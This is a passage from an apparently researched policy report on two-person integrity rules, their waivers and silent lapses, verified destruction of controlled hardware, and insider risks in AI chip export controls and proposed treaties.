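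Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial in a simulated emergency, with about 20 teams in each group. When a dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of nurses who checked alone noticed, compared with 33% of pairs. The groups were small enough that this difference could be chance, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the error. When the vial contained the wrong drug, 54% of single nurses and all of the pairs noticed.

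A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) covered 13 studies of double-checking. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those found a significant reduction in errors. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

### From mistakes to theft

The scarcity of independent checks should worry anyone who relies on two signatures. At the children's hospital, an auditor who looked only at whether a second nurse had taken part would have recorded about 94% compliance with the rule. A destruction record could likewise show compliance when the second signer had not checked independently.

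In other ways, theft is harder to catch than error. A thief can distract the partner or wait until the partner leaves, while a nurse who misreads a label does not choose when to do so and wants the other nurse to notice the mistake.

There are also reasons to expect a second person to be more effective against theft than against medication errors. Spotting a wrong dose takes knowledge and concentration, but even a bored colleague may notice someone slipping a hard drive into a bag. A second person's presence may also deter someone who is thinking of stealing, while deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes. If deterrence is the main benefit of a two-person rule, most of that benefit will not show up in studies of medication errors.

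Hospitals also have a practice that more closely resembles destroying controlled hardware. American hospitals generally require a second member of staff to watch a nurse discard the unused part of an opioid dose, because some nurses steal the drug. Comparing how much went missing before and after a hospital introduced witnesses would be more relevant to controlled hardware than any of these error rates, although the comparison would include only losses that somebody noticed.

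## What happens when the rule is suspended to save money?

A manager can easily see what a two-person rule costs. The second person is on every timesheet and seems to spend much of the day watching a colleague work. The thefts that the rule prevents don't appear in the accounts. If the manager suspends the rule and nothing goes missing for a year, the decision will look sensible even if the risk has risen a great deal.

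Two-person rules make scheduling harder as well as adding to wages. A retired US Navy cryptologist recalled in a 2005 online discussion that the rule introduced after John Walker's arrest made scheduling very hard. Some staff knew the combination to a safe's outer lock and others knew the inner one, and someone from each group had to be available at all times. This is one person's anecdote, but simple arithmetic makes it believable.

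Suppose four people work in a store and each is away one working day in ten, independently of the others. If any of them may open the store alone, it has to stay shut only when all four are away, which happens one day in 10,000. If opening it takes two combinations, and two people know each one, it has to stay shut whenever both people who know the same combination are away. That happens on about 2% of days, or five working days a year, and on each of them somebody will be tempted to share a combination.

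An organisation can stop applying the rule in three ways:

- A waiver is a formal, recorded permission to depart from the rule for a stated time.
- Narrowing changes the rule itself, so that it covers fewer items or situations.
- In a silent lapse, the rule stays on paper but understaffed teams stop following it.

Waiving the two-person rule or narrowing its scope leaves documents that an auditor can read, but if people stop following the rule without a formal decision, the auditor may find only a log full of paired signatures, as if the rule were still being followed.

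### Waivers and exceptions in the Air Force

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) required two-person integrity for Top Secret keys and the machines that generate them. A unit that wanted to let people work alone needed a waiver from Air Force Communications Agency headquarters, and the Air Force suggested trying a new work schedule before applying. Anyone who would have sole access first had to enrol in a special access programme. Units had to report any breach of the rule.

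This procedure took the decision away from the commander who was short of staff. Local commanders could still decide some smaller matters, such as whether to allow up to 24 extra hours to destroy used keys. But the paragraph on waivers set no time limit and required no special count. Units already had to inventory their keys regularly, but these inventories would not reveal copying like Walker's.

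The same instruction contained a much weaker kind of waiver. Two officials had to sign each destruction report, one who destroyed the material and one who witnessed its destruction. In tactical, mobile or emergency conditions, the official destroying the material could waive the requirement that the witness hold a security clearance and let the witness examine only the front cover. That official could therefore limit what the witness saw, even though the witness was there to check the official's work.

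The Air Force also made four permanent exceptions to two-person integrity:

- certain nuclear weapons codes, which probably had their own two-person controls
- keys in unopened protective packaging from the NSA
- keys that a unit generated locally for immediate use
- material in tactical situations, meaning with a unit deployed in the field

Under the packaging exception, one cleared person could carry a sealed package across a base alone, but a second had to inspect it for tampering when it arrived. This saved labour because the inspection took only a few minutes, while an escort would have been needed for the whole trip.

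The tactical exception removed more protection, because it let a field unit without a suitable safe leave Top Secret keys in someone's personal custody. The unit may have had no better option, but the keys were just as valuable to a spy there as at headquarters. The Air Force did not give reasons for the exceptions, so it is unclear whether cost influenced any of them.

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1995) had the same four exceptions and the same headquarters waiver, so the main rule did not narrow between the two editions. The Air Force had revised the list of exceptions since 1994 but did not explain how.

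One detail did become looser. In 1995 a unit could keep Top Secret keys in a non-standard safe with two padlocks if the safe was in a "Class A" vault or a secure facility staffed around the clock. By 1997 the words "Class A" were gone, so any vault would do. The change may have been meant only to tidy the terms, but deleting two words is enough to loosen a rule, and few readers would notice.

### The rule the NRC never adopted

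The dispute at the NRC was over whether to impose a two-person rule at all. In 2011 the agency's staff proposed one for plants that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel. It would have required two qualified people to be present whenever workers sealed containers, took inventory or transferred nuclear material, and whenever they handled it without some other active control. The Department of Energy had used a two-person rule at its own sites for decades.

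The NRC's "backfit rule" brought cost into the argument. Before the agency makes existing plants change their procedures, its staff must normally show that the change would add substantial protection and be worth the cost. The staff said this was unnecessary because the two-person rule was about collecting accurate information, which the backfit rule does not cover. In 2012 the commissioners approved the proposal for public comment, but told the staff to address the backfit question more thoroughly. The staff kept their position, and in 2013 all five commissioners voted against publishing the proposal.

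In *Comments accompanying Chairman Macfarlane's vote on COMSECY-12-0026*, NRC Chairman Allison Macfarlane called the rule useful, mainly against insiders. She therefore rejected the staff's argument that it was a record-keeping rule, since a rule that makes theft harder does more than improve the records. Commissioner William Ostendorff questioned whether the rule was justified when nobody had quantified its security benefit. The staff had presented the rule as record-keeping and so avoided the analysis that might have persuaded him.

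In *Staff Requirements* that May, the commission's acting secretary, Andrew Bates, passed on the decision. The staff could either do the analysis or take out the two-person rule and consider it later, and they took it out.

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the decision in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (2013). He cited staff estimates that the rule would cost $165,000 at the three most sensitive plants, one of them still under construction, and about $550,000 at eight others. He considered the benefits self-evident and saw no sensible way to do a numerical cost-benefit analysis of preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb.

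Lyman was right that the costs were small, but the commissioners could have used a rougher calculation. Suppose a theft of bomb material would do $10 billion of harm, which is probably far too low if anyone set off a bomb made from it. The $165,000 would then be worth spending if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than about one in 60,000. The commissioners didn't need to know the exact probability of a theft to debate whether the rule would do that. The case for the rule is weaker at the other eight plants, because nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further.

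Dropping the proposal may have made little immediate difference. According to the draft the commissioners rejected, workers at all the fuel plants already worked in pairs to move material between areas, and at many plants they also took inventory in pairs. But these practices were voluntary, so a plant could end them without asking anyone.

The NRC's staff recognised this problem elsewhere in the same package. In *Draft Final Rule* (2018), Margaret Doane, the agency's executive director for operations, asked the commission to approve the rest of the package, without the two-person rule. She cited the agency's principle that voluntary industry efforts should not replace regulation where adequate protection is in question. The remaining package would have cost plants about $3.6 million at the start and $348,000 a year after that.

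The commission rejected this version too. Vietti-Cook (2019), in *Staff Requirements*, told the staff in April to stop work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations* (2019) announced the end of the project in July. Because the NRC had never adopted this two-person rule, ending the project did not suspend it.

### Security savings in 2026

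In June 2026 the NRC proposed much broader changes, mostly for nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would turn detailed requirements on access to different parts of a plant into voluntary guidance. Plants would still have to keep unauthorised people out, but with more freedom to choose how. If the NRC adopts the proposal, a plant could drop a specific access measure without a waiver, provided its other measures still met the general standard.

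The NRC estimated that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounted future savings. The package also covers drug testing, armed guards and much else, so the total does not show how much plants would save on access control.

Under some of the proposals, plants would have to audit their own personnel screening programmes every three years instead of every two, and their contractors' programmes every two years instead of every year. They would also stop rechecking the credit histories of people who already had access. Dropping the credit checks may do little harm, since the evidence that credit reports predict fraud is weak. The longer gap between audits could let a screening failure continue for an extra year.

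The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quoted Lyman as saying that the clear aim of the proposed changes was to save reactor owners money. He also objected that the NRC had recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. The group welcomed one part of the proposal, stronger protection against theft of a more highly enriched type of reactor fuel. The NRC maintains that plants would remain adequately secure.

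The NRC is also retiring eight of its 11 security inspection procedures and moving their most important contents into two new ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Its staff had proposed cutting the annual inspection hours for mock attacks from 287 to between 149 and 170, according to the society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Mock attacks test a plant's defences against armed outsiders, so this cut has little bearing on insider threats. It is too early to tell whether any of these changes will affect theft.

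### When the rule lapses quietly

A short-staffed team can stop following a two-person rule without any change in policy. For example, one person might open the store alone and the other sign the log later. The NSA was still struggling to apply two-person access years after ordering it, although its auditors blamed poor planning rather than a lack of money.

The FBI's practice of removing drives from Top Secret computers to cut shipping costs is a clearer example of a saving that weakened a control, though that control was not a two-person rule.

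When staff silently skip the two-person rule, the store can face as much risk as it would under a waiver, with much worse evidence of what happened. If staff open a store 1,000 times a year, a three-month waiver would let them work alone about 250 times. They would also work alone about 250 times if they had no waiver but skipped the second person at one opening in four.

After the waiver, someone investigating a missing server would know when people had worked alone. After the silent lapse, the investigator couldn't tell this from the log, because it would show two names for all 1,000 openings. A colleague who had signed as a favour without being there could become a suspect, and would have a reason to keep lying.

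Managers can look for lapses by comparing the signatures with leave records and door logs. A second signature from someone who was on holiday was probably falsified. Managers can also make it easy for a team to admit that it doesn't have enough people. If the usual response is a reprimand, the team will learn to falsify the log instead of reporting the shortage.

### What a suspension saves

Suppose each of the 1,000 openings takes an hour of the second person's time, at $60 an hour. Suspending the rule for three months then saves 250 × $60, or $15,000. If a diverted server costs $300,000 to replace, the saving is lost once the suspension raises the chance of losing one by 5 percentage points:

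$15,000 / $300,000 = 0.05

A rise in risk from 1% to 6% would be enough, but it is hard to say whether suspending the rule would cause one that large. Walker and the uranium thief Leonid Smirnov both stole where no two-person rule was in force, so their cases show the danger of leaving people alone, but not what happens when an organisation lifts an established rule.

The $15,000 may also be an overestimate. If the second person is a salaried employee who would be in the building anyway, suspending the rule frees some of that person's time but does not reduce the payroll.

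Whether a shorter suspension is proportionally safer depends on how thieves behave. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone in the store would take a server the first time they were alone. If that person works on the first day, the expected loss that day is $15,000, while suspending the rule for the day's four openings saves only $240. Cutting the suspension from three months to a week would remove most of the saving but might barely reduce the risk.

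The calculation also depends heavily on the harm from a loss.

| Harm from one loss | Rise in risk that cancels a $15,000 saving |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | 5 percentage points |
| $3 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| $30 million | 0.05 percentage points |

Replacement cost usually understates the cost of losing controlled hardware. Governments control hardware because of the harm the wrong person could do with it, which the purchase price does not include. The organisation that lost the item may also face an investigation and a fine, as Bechtel Jacobs did after Oakley's theft.

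Replacement cost is the wrong measure for equipment awaiting destruction. The owner does not want to replace the equipment, so the cost is zero, and any saving would seem to justify suspending the rule.

### What a defensible waiver contains

The person who approves a waiver should not be someone whose budget benefits from it. A store manager who saves the $15,000 will bear little of the harm if a server ends up with a hostile government. The Air Force's requirement to apply to headquarters for a waiver is a reasonable model, provided headquarters is not the office demanding the savings.

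The waiver also needs an end date, and extending it should require a new decision. Otherwise people will treat each month without a known theft as proof that the second person was unnecessary, although a theft may not have been discovered yet. Publishing the dates widely tells insiders when they can expect to be alone, so only people who need the dates for their jobs should have them.

While the waiver lasts, staff should open the store only for urgent work. Each opening they postpone until the second person returns removes an opportunity for someone to steal while alone.

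People who do not run the store should count its contents before the waiver starts and again when it ends. Without the first count, nobody could tell whether a missing item disappeared during the waiver or before it. The counters should also check that no item has been swapped for a replica. Counting cannot rule out that someone copied a cryptographic key, so a unit should replace any key that someone has handled alone.

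These conditions use up much of the saving. In the example, suppose half of the 250 openings can wait. They will still need two people later, so the waiver saves only $7,500. If the store holds 500 items and two people spend two minutes on each item in each count, the two counts take about 67 hours of staff time and cost $4,000. That leaves $3,500, which a 1.2 percentage point rise in risk would cancel. Cameras and seals could reduce the risk during the waiver, but they also cost money.

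Waiving the two-person rule is easier to defend when a unit has urgent work and no second person available than when it has the people but wants to spend less on them.

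## How can a destruction procedure prove that the equipment is gone?

To prove that a particular server is gone, its owner has to show that somebody destroyed a server and that it was the one on the list. Shredded metal is good evidence that a server was destroyed but poor evidence of which one, because the shredder also destroys the serial numbers.

Official forms don't always close this gap. DoD (2022), the US Department of Defense's manual on making surplus military equipment unusable, includes a sample destruction certificate. It has spaces for a quantity and for a stock number or description, but none for a serial number. A stock number identifies a type of equipment, so a certificate for ten radios would be equally true of any ten radios of that type. (The form also refers to a turn-in document, which may identify the items individually.)

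The July 2025 public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) recommended a certificate for each storage device, with its maker, model and serial number, the method used and the names of the people who checked the result. The draft also pointed out that if an organisation loses track of devices before they reach the destruction site, its certificates prove only that it dealt with the devices that arrived. The final edition, published that September, leaves most erasing techniques to outside standards, according to NIST's announcement.

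Under the U.S. Air Force's 1995 rules for cryptographic material, some items were tracked by individual number and others only by quantity. Counting by quantity is fine when nobody would gain by swapping one item for another. It is a bad way to track servers, because someone could swap a working server for a dead one without changing the count.

The same rules had a category called "presumed destruction". When the crew of a transient aircraft took keys and probably would not report back, the issuing office had them sign a statement that they understood the destruction rules. It then filed the signed receipt with the destruction certificates. An auditor who treated everything in that file as proof would have counted keys as destroyed when nobody had reported destroying them.

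### The wrong server in the shredder

A thief can pass a count by leaving a substitute, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Those dummies were still in a warehouse, where an inspector could have tested one, but nobody can test a substitute after it has been shredded.

The substitute might be a hollow replica, a broken server of the same model with the stolen server's label, or the original server with its valuable chips removed. A scanner can't detect the last of these, because both the label and the case are genuine.

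Arms control researchers have worked on a harder version of this problem. A country that has promised to dismantle a warhead could present a fake and keep the real one. Treaties have long lacked a reliable, hoax-proof way to verify dismantlement without revealing secrets, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017). Inspectors can't open the object because its design is secret. One approach is to compare it with a template, an object they already accept as a genuine warhead. The experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) used neutrons to compare objects without acquiring data about them.

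The comparison is reliable only if the template is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves open how to establish this, because the answer depends on classified details of how a country has kept custody of its weapons. So even a very good physical test relies on a chain of custody.

Each side may also distrust the measuring equipment. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes that the inspectors supply several identical sets. The host can take apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably.

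A server's owner can check for a fake much more easily, because the owner can open the machine, switch it on and give it work to do. If a server can pass the test only by doing a demanding calculation at full speed, a substitute would need chips about as good as the originals, so the thief would gain little even if the swap went undetected.

### From retirement to the storeroom

The procedure begins when the owner retires the equipment and someone lists the serial numbers of each server and of the boards or chips that make it worth stealing. One dishonest person could leave a server off this list, and every later check would find nothing missing. Someone who does not handle the servers should therefore compile the list from the records of machines in service.

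A destruction procedure also has to account for parts. In *Small Arms Turn In Steps*, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which disposes of surplus American military equipment, tells units to list any parts missing from a weapon they turn in. Without this list, someone could remove a part on the way and claim that it was never there.

Staff then disable the equipment, so that anyone who steals it later gets less from it. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of erasing a storage device at the user's desk before sending it away. In a cryptographic erase, staff destroy the key that encrypted the device's data, which leaves the data permanently scrambled.

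The drive still works afterwards, however, because the guide is about protecting data. An AI server also still works after it is wiped, so its owner has to break or remove the parts that do the controlled work. The DoD manual calls the features that staff must destroy "key points", and for some equipment only these have to be destroyed.

Disabling a server makes it harder to identify. A disabled genuine server behaves just like a dead one that a thief has swapped in, so staff have to test each server before they disable it. Two people should test, disable and seal the server in one sitting, because a lone employee could make the swap between those steps or record a test that never took place.

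A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last inspection. Under the U.S. Air Force rules, a sealed package had to contain a list of its contents, and the responsible officer initialed across the seal so that tampering would be obvious. Locked toolboxes and tackle boxes did not count as sealed packages. Someone with the key can open a locked box and close it again without leaving a mark.

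An insider might replace a broken seal with a new one, so each seal needs a unique number or pattern. Someone with no access to the storeroom should keep the record of these.

Equipment awaiting destruction should also be stored only briefly. Air Force units normally had 12 hours to destroy keys that had gone out of use, but one box of the FBI's loose drives had been in storage for 21 months.

### From the storeroom to the machine

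American rules on controlled drugs are unusually precise about transport. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reorganised them in *Disposal of Controlled Substances* (2014), and the current text is in eCFR's *Destruction of Controlled Substances*. When a business registered to hold such drugs takes them to an unregistered outside plant for destruction, two of its employees must travel with the drugs, watch the loading and unloading, and stay until the drugs are "non-retrievable". The trip must be direct, without unrelated or long stops. A driver working alone could remove a box on the way and blame the people who loaded the van, but under this rule the driver would need the other employee's help.

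When a business hands its drugs to a company authorised to accept them for destruction, the rule only requires the business's two employees to watch until the transfer is complete. They do not have to see the destruction. Nikhil Parekh stole devices at the equivalent point, after the clients had handed them over.

Under the DLA's procedure for small arms, the unit giving up the weapons updates its own registry and sends the shipment record electronically, while a list of serial numbers travels with the weapons. On arrival, staff read the serial number on each weapon and accept the weapon only if the number matches the paperwork, according to DLA's *Small Arms Disposal Process*. A dishonest driver might be able to alter the list in transit, but not the electronic record.

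Checking equipment on arrival is not enough if it then goes back into storage. The DLA's site at Anniston, Alabama, stores the equipment it receives until staff are ready to destroy it at Odenville, roughly 30 miles away (Shamberger, 2023, *Anniston field site plays a vital role for disposition of DEMIL material*). Someone could swap the equipment while it is in storage or on the journey.

Staff should therefore recheck each unit's seal and identity beside the machine. The person holding the unit should read its number aloud without seeing the record, while a colleague checks the number against the record.

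### At the machine

The DLA shreds surplus rifles and pistols at Anniston in a machine nicknamed Captain Crunch. Bacchus (2016), in *Captain Crunch provides unique service for DoD*, reported that staff verify the serial number of every weapon before they feed it in. The machine needs at least three people. One loads it, and two watch the conveyor belts and send back any piece that isn't properly crushed. In 2010 the agency destroyed over 97,000 weapons at two sites, so checking serial numbers seems practical even at high volume.

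An observer watching the belts catches pieces that survive the blades. Somebody also has to watch the few metres between the serial number check and the blades, because an operator could set a unit aside there after scanning it.

How small the pieces must be depends on what the owner is protecting. The U.S. Air Force required staff to burn paper keys to white ash or chop them into pieces no larger than five millimetres, because a spy might read a surviving fragment. Chandramouli and Hibbard warned that shredding is becoming inadequate for all but the least sensitive data, as devices store data more densely and their materials get harder. If a government controls a chip only for what it can do, larger pieces are acceptable, as long as nobody can make a working chip from them. Four-inch lengths of Roy Oakley's barrier, by contrast, still revealed a secret.

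The DoD manual requires officials to watch the destruction. They may inspect the remains instead only if they cannot watch and the chain of custody is continuous. The custody condition is sensible because without that record, officials could not tell which equipment the remains came from.

Weighing the scrap adds a little evidence. Suppose 200 servers weigh 60 kg each, and each contains eight valuable boards of 1.5 kg. The scrap should weigh 12,000 kg. A missing server would make it 0.5% too light, which a good industrial scale could detect if little dust escapes. A missing board would make it only about 0.01% too light, which is too little to notice. If staff weigh each server before shredding it, a missing board is easy to detect because it makes the server 2.5% too light. A thief could add ballast to make up the weight, so weighing can only supplement a test of the server.

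The people who did the work and those who watched it then sign the form. Under the Air Force rules, neither the official who destroyed the material nor the witness could sign until they had checked the remains, the machine and the area around it. This prevents people from filling in the form before doing the work, or without doing it at all.

The Defense Department requires signatures from a certifier, who did the work or watched it, and a verifier. The certifier may work for a contractor, but the verifier must be a government employee, generally one level more senior. A contractor who wanted to certify that a stolen server had been destroyed would therefore also need a government employee to sign. Seniority makes the verifier harder to pressure, although a busy manager may be more likely to sign without looking.

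Both systems threaten liars with prosecution. Signing a false military certificate is a felony, and two employees sign the drug form, DEA's *Destruction of Controlled Substances*, under penalty of perjury. The business that destroyed the drugs keeps this form and submits it only if the DEA asks, so the record stays with the people whose honesty it is supposed to establish. Air Force units, by contrast, had to send a copy of their records for individually numbered material to the office that had issued it, by the first working day after the material went out of use.

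### Substitutes for a second person on site

An organisation may not have two people to spare for this. Some alternatives can stop a theft, while others only help explain it afterwards.

| Substitute | What it can detect | Does it prevent theft? | What the owner pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | A removal or swap in view of the camera | No, beyond deterring people who expect someone to watch it | Cameras, storage and a reviewer's time |
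| Remote witness on live video | The same, and skipped steps | Yes, if the witness can halt the work in time | The witness's time, but no travel |
| Tamper-evident seals | Opening of a container between two inspections | No | Seals, record-keeping and inspections |
| Outside contractor | Whatever its staff notice and report | Only if its staff are honest or someone watches them | A fee, and the owner's own witness |
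| Destruction on the owner's premises | Nothing by itself | Yes, for thefts in transit or at another firm's site | A machine, or a visit from a mobile one |

A remote witness is much more useful than a recording, but the person holding the camera controls what the witness sees. The witness should therefore give the instructions, for example by choosing a server and asking the operator to turn it round and read out the seal number. An operator playing old footage can't do this. A remote witness still can't lift a server to check whether it is too light.

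*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes the Letterpress Exercise, which tested custody procedures for warheads and looked at electrical and mechanical seals and reflective particle tags. These tags contain tiny reflective flakes in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a later photograph.

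Outside contractors can work well under supervision. In *Defense Logistics Agency Disposition Services Needs to Improve Demilitarization Program Self-Assessment Evaluations* (2016), the DoD Inspector General found that the agency was controlling military property both at its own site in Tucson and at a contractor that mutilated equipment on its behalf. The Inspector General credited physical security, inventory reviews and disposal controls, but found that the agency needed to improve how it inspected itself.

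Contractors can also make it unclear who counts as a valid witness. The drug rule requires two employees of the business itself. In a presentation about the 2014 changes, WMHS (2014) listed tests of who counts as an employee, such as whether the business can discipline the person, and noted that the requirement would be a challenge for hospitals that hire many nurses through agencies or outsource the whole pharmacy. The restriction is inconvenient, but a witness is more reliable if the owner of the goods can punish them for lying.

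Destroying equipment on the owner's premises prevents theft in transit. The owner still has to watch the work, since a visiting crew could drive away with whatever it did not shred. The owner may also lack the right machine or expertise. The Air Force reserved routine destruction of cryptographic equipment for its depots, where specialists could do the work, but sending the equipment there lengthened the chain of custody.

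Public figures for the cost of these substitutes are scarce, but the cost of the second person they replace is easy to estimate. If a server takes ten minutes to test, disable and seal, and another five to check and shred, the second person would work 50 hours on a batch of 200. At $60 an hour, that is $3,000, or $15 a server, plus pay for the time spent travelling with the load. Cameras and someone to review the footage would save money only if they cost less than that total per batch.

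### One missing server out of 200

Suppose a company sends those 200 servers through the whole procedure. Someone who took no part in the work then compares the retirement list with the seal record, the counts at each stage and the certificates. Where a theft shows up in these records depends on how the thief did it.

| What happened to one server | Count at sealing, loading, arrival and the shredder | Where the theft surfaces |
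|---|---|---|
| Somebody took it from the storeroom | 200, 199, 199, 199 | At loading |
| Somebody took it from the van | 200, 200, 199, 199 | On arrival |
| Somebody swapped it for a dead one before the test | 200 throughout | At the test |
| Somebody swapped it after sealing | 200 throughout | At the shredder, where the seal does not match the record |
| Somebody removed a board after sealing | 200 throughout | At the shredder, from the seal or the weight |
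| The operator scanned it and set it aside | 200 throughout | At the shredder, if a witness follows each unit in; otherwise perhaps when staff weigh the scrap |
| Somebody left it off the retirement list | 199 throughout | Nowhere in the procedure |

The count never changes in five of the seven cases. A company that relied on counting would catch the thefts from the storeroom and the van, but in most of the other cases it would issue 200 certificates.

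If one of the 200 servers were dead, a random test of 20 would have only a 10% chance of including it. Staff would do better to test all 200, since the second person's share of the testing costs only $10 a server.

When a count comes up short, shredding has to wait until the shortfall has been investigated. If staff expect 200 servers and shred the 199 that arrive, they destroy the best evidence of what happened. The missing server might be on the wrong pallet under another server's label, and some of the 199 might be substitutes. Investigators can check both possibilities only while the servers are intact.

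The server that somebody left off the retirement list is the hardest to find, because all 199 certificates would be true and every seal would match. To discover the theft, the company would have to compare that list with its purchase records or with a list of the machines running the month before.

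## What would AI chip controls need to guard against insiders?

In the last example, the company wanted all 200 servers destroyed and needed protection only from thieves. With AI chips, the owner itself may want to keep them. A company could promise its government that it will scrap a batch of chips, then secretly keep using them, and a government could do the same after signing a treaty.

US controls restrict where advanced AI chips may go and who may use them. No treaty yet requires every chip to be counted, kept in a monitored building and destroyed under supervision. Those duties appear only in proposals, which are mostly about dishonest states and companies and contain little about dishonest employees.

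### US controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has tightened controls on AI chips in stages since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

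The new rule mainly targets rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still use them remotely in another country's data centre, and BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies getting around the restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

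The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each H100 therefore counts for 989 × 16, or 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 758 of them. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US.

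*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviewed the checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. Two bills were before Congress at the time. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use. The November rule addresses remote use indirectly, by licensing the chips that go into the data centre.

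AI chip controls depend heavily on what exporters know and report. A salesperson who hides a buyer's plans from the company's compliance staff can defeat the licensing rules, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro.

BIS also has no current count of the chips each buyer holds. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its records show only how many a buyer has received over time. Data centres in a special approval scheme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. At most sites, an employee could remove chips without creating a discrepancy in any record the government holds.

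### Proposals to count, concentrate and destroy chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapted methods from nuclear treaties to work out how inspectors could account for AI chips. He warned that a country could divert chips from an "elimination facility", a site that destroys unwanted chips, by falsely reporting that it had melted them. He suggested that inspectors watch the destruction or that surveillance equipment record it.

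As an alternative, he suggested making owners store the chips until they were unusable or obsolete. This makes sense for keeping the newest chips from a state, but it is a bad idea if the worry is a thief, who would have more time to steal the chips and could still sell them when they were old.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six large companies would be enough to start it. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, which would give every company a reason to guard its stock. But if a destruction certificate ended that liability, the last company in the chain would also have a reason to report a missing chip as destroyed.

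Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a harder case, in which the United States and China distrust each other and either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. International inspectors would visit declared data centres and check a random sample of chips against a registry, with cameras watching between visits if necessary. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory because a lost chip looks like any other computer equipment from a distance and is hard to find.

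The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the development of AI much smarter than people until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Each country would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move.

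Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had arranged for their destruction to be certified. This is a sensible default, because an owner gains nothing by declaring a chip broken. Nobody could destroy chips unsupervised or sell their parts without permission. But the draft leaves the destruction procedure to an annex that nobody has written.

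These proposals were designed for different opponents, and each leaves a gap where an employee or inspector might act for personal gain.

| Proposal | Main opponent | What its plan for tracking chips leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | A state hiding chips | Employees or inspectors who act for themselves |
| Belfield | States and companies that divert chips | Insiders who falsify the registry, though he mentions insider threats to AI models |
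| Scher and Thiergart | States with very large budgets | Who may be alone with the chips, though they call for security against theft |
| Scher and colleagues | States, companies and smugglers | How many people must watch destruction, and how to detect a bribed inspector |
| Avellar and Grunewald | State-linked buyers, shell companies and brokers | A lone employee |

The draft treaty treats insiders mainly as a source of help. Countries would have to protect employees, contractors and officials who reported hidden chips or false declarations, and offer them and their families asylum. These protections could matter a great deal at an elimination facility, where only the people who work there may be able to tell that a certificate is false.

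### When the host is the diverter

Two-person integrity works only if the organisation wants it to. If a government orders two of its technicians to keep a pallet of chips but record it as destroyed, both will probably obey. In the earlier model, the risk is then the same as with no partner, and adding more technicians from the same side would not reduce it.

The two people therefore have to answer to different parties. Under domestic rules, one could work for the company and the other for the government, much as the Defense Department requires a government employee to verify a contractor's work. Under a treaty, they could come from rival states. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that AI training runs above a certain size require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Their draft does not extend this requirement to destroying chips, although it would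 suit that task at least as well.

A pair from rival states still offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose China wanted to keep some chips that it had agreed to destroy at a site in China. The Chinese inspector would go along, so only the American could stop it. If China had a 10% chance of bribing, threatening or distracting the American, it would have the same chance of keeping the chips. With two American inspectors who failed independently, the chance would fall to 1%. Each side should therefore send two people to the other's sites, so that a working pair remains even if everyone on the host's side is under orders to cheat.

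The host still needs its own witness, who can contradict a false accusation or stop a visitor from copying secrets, but it should not get to choose the visitors. Under the draft treaty, the inspected country would approve the inspectors sent to suspicious sites, so it could reject any it expected to be difficult.

### Secrecy, bribery and staffing

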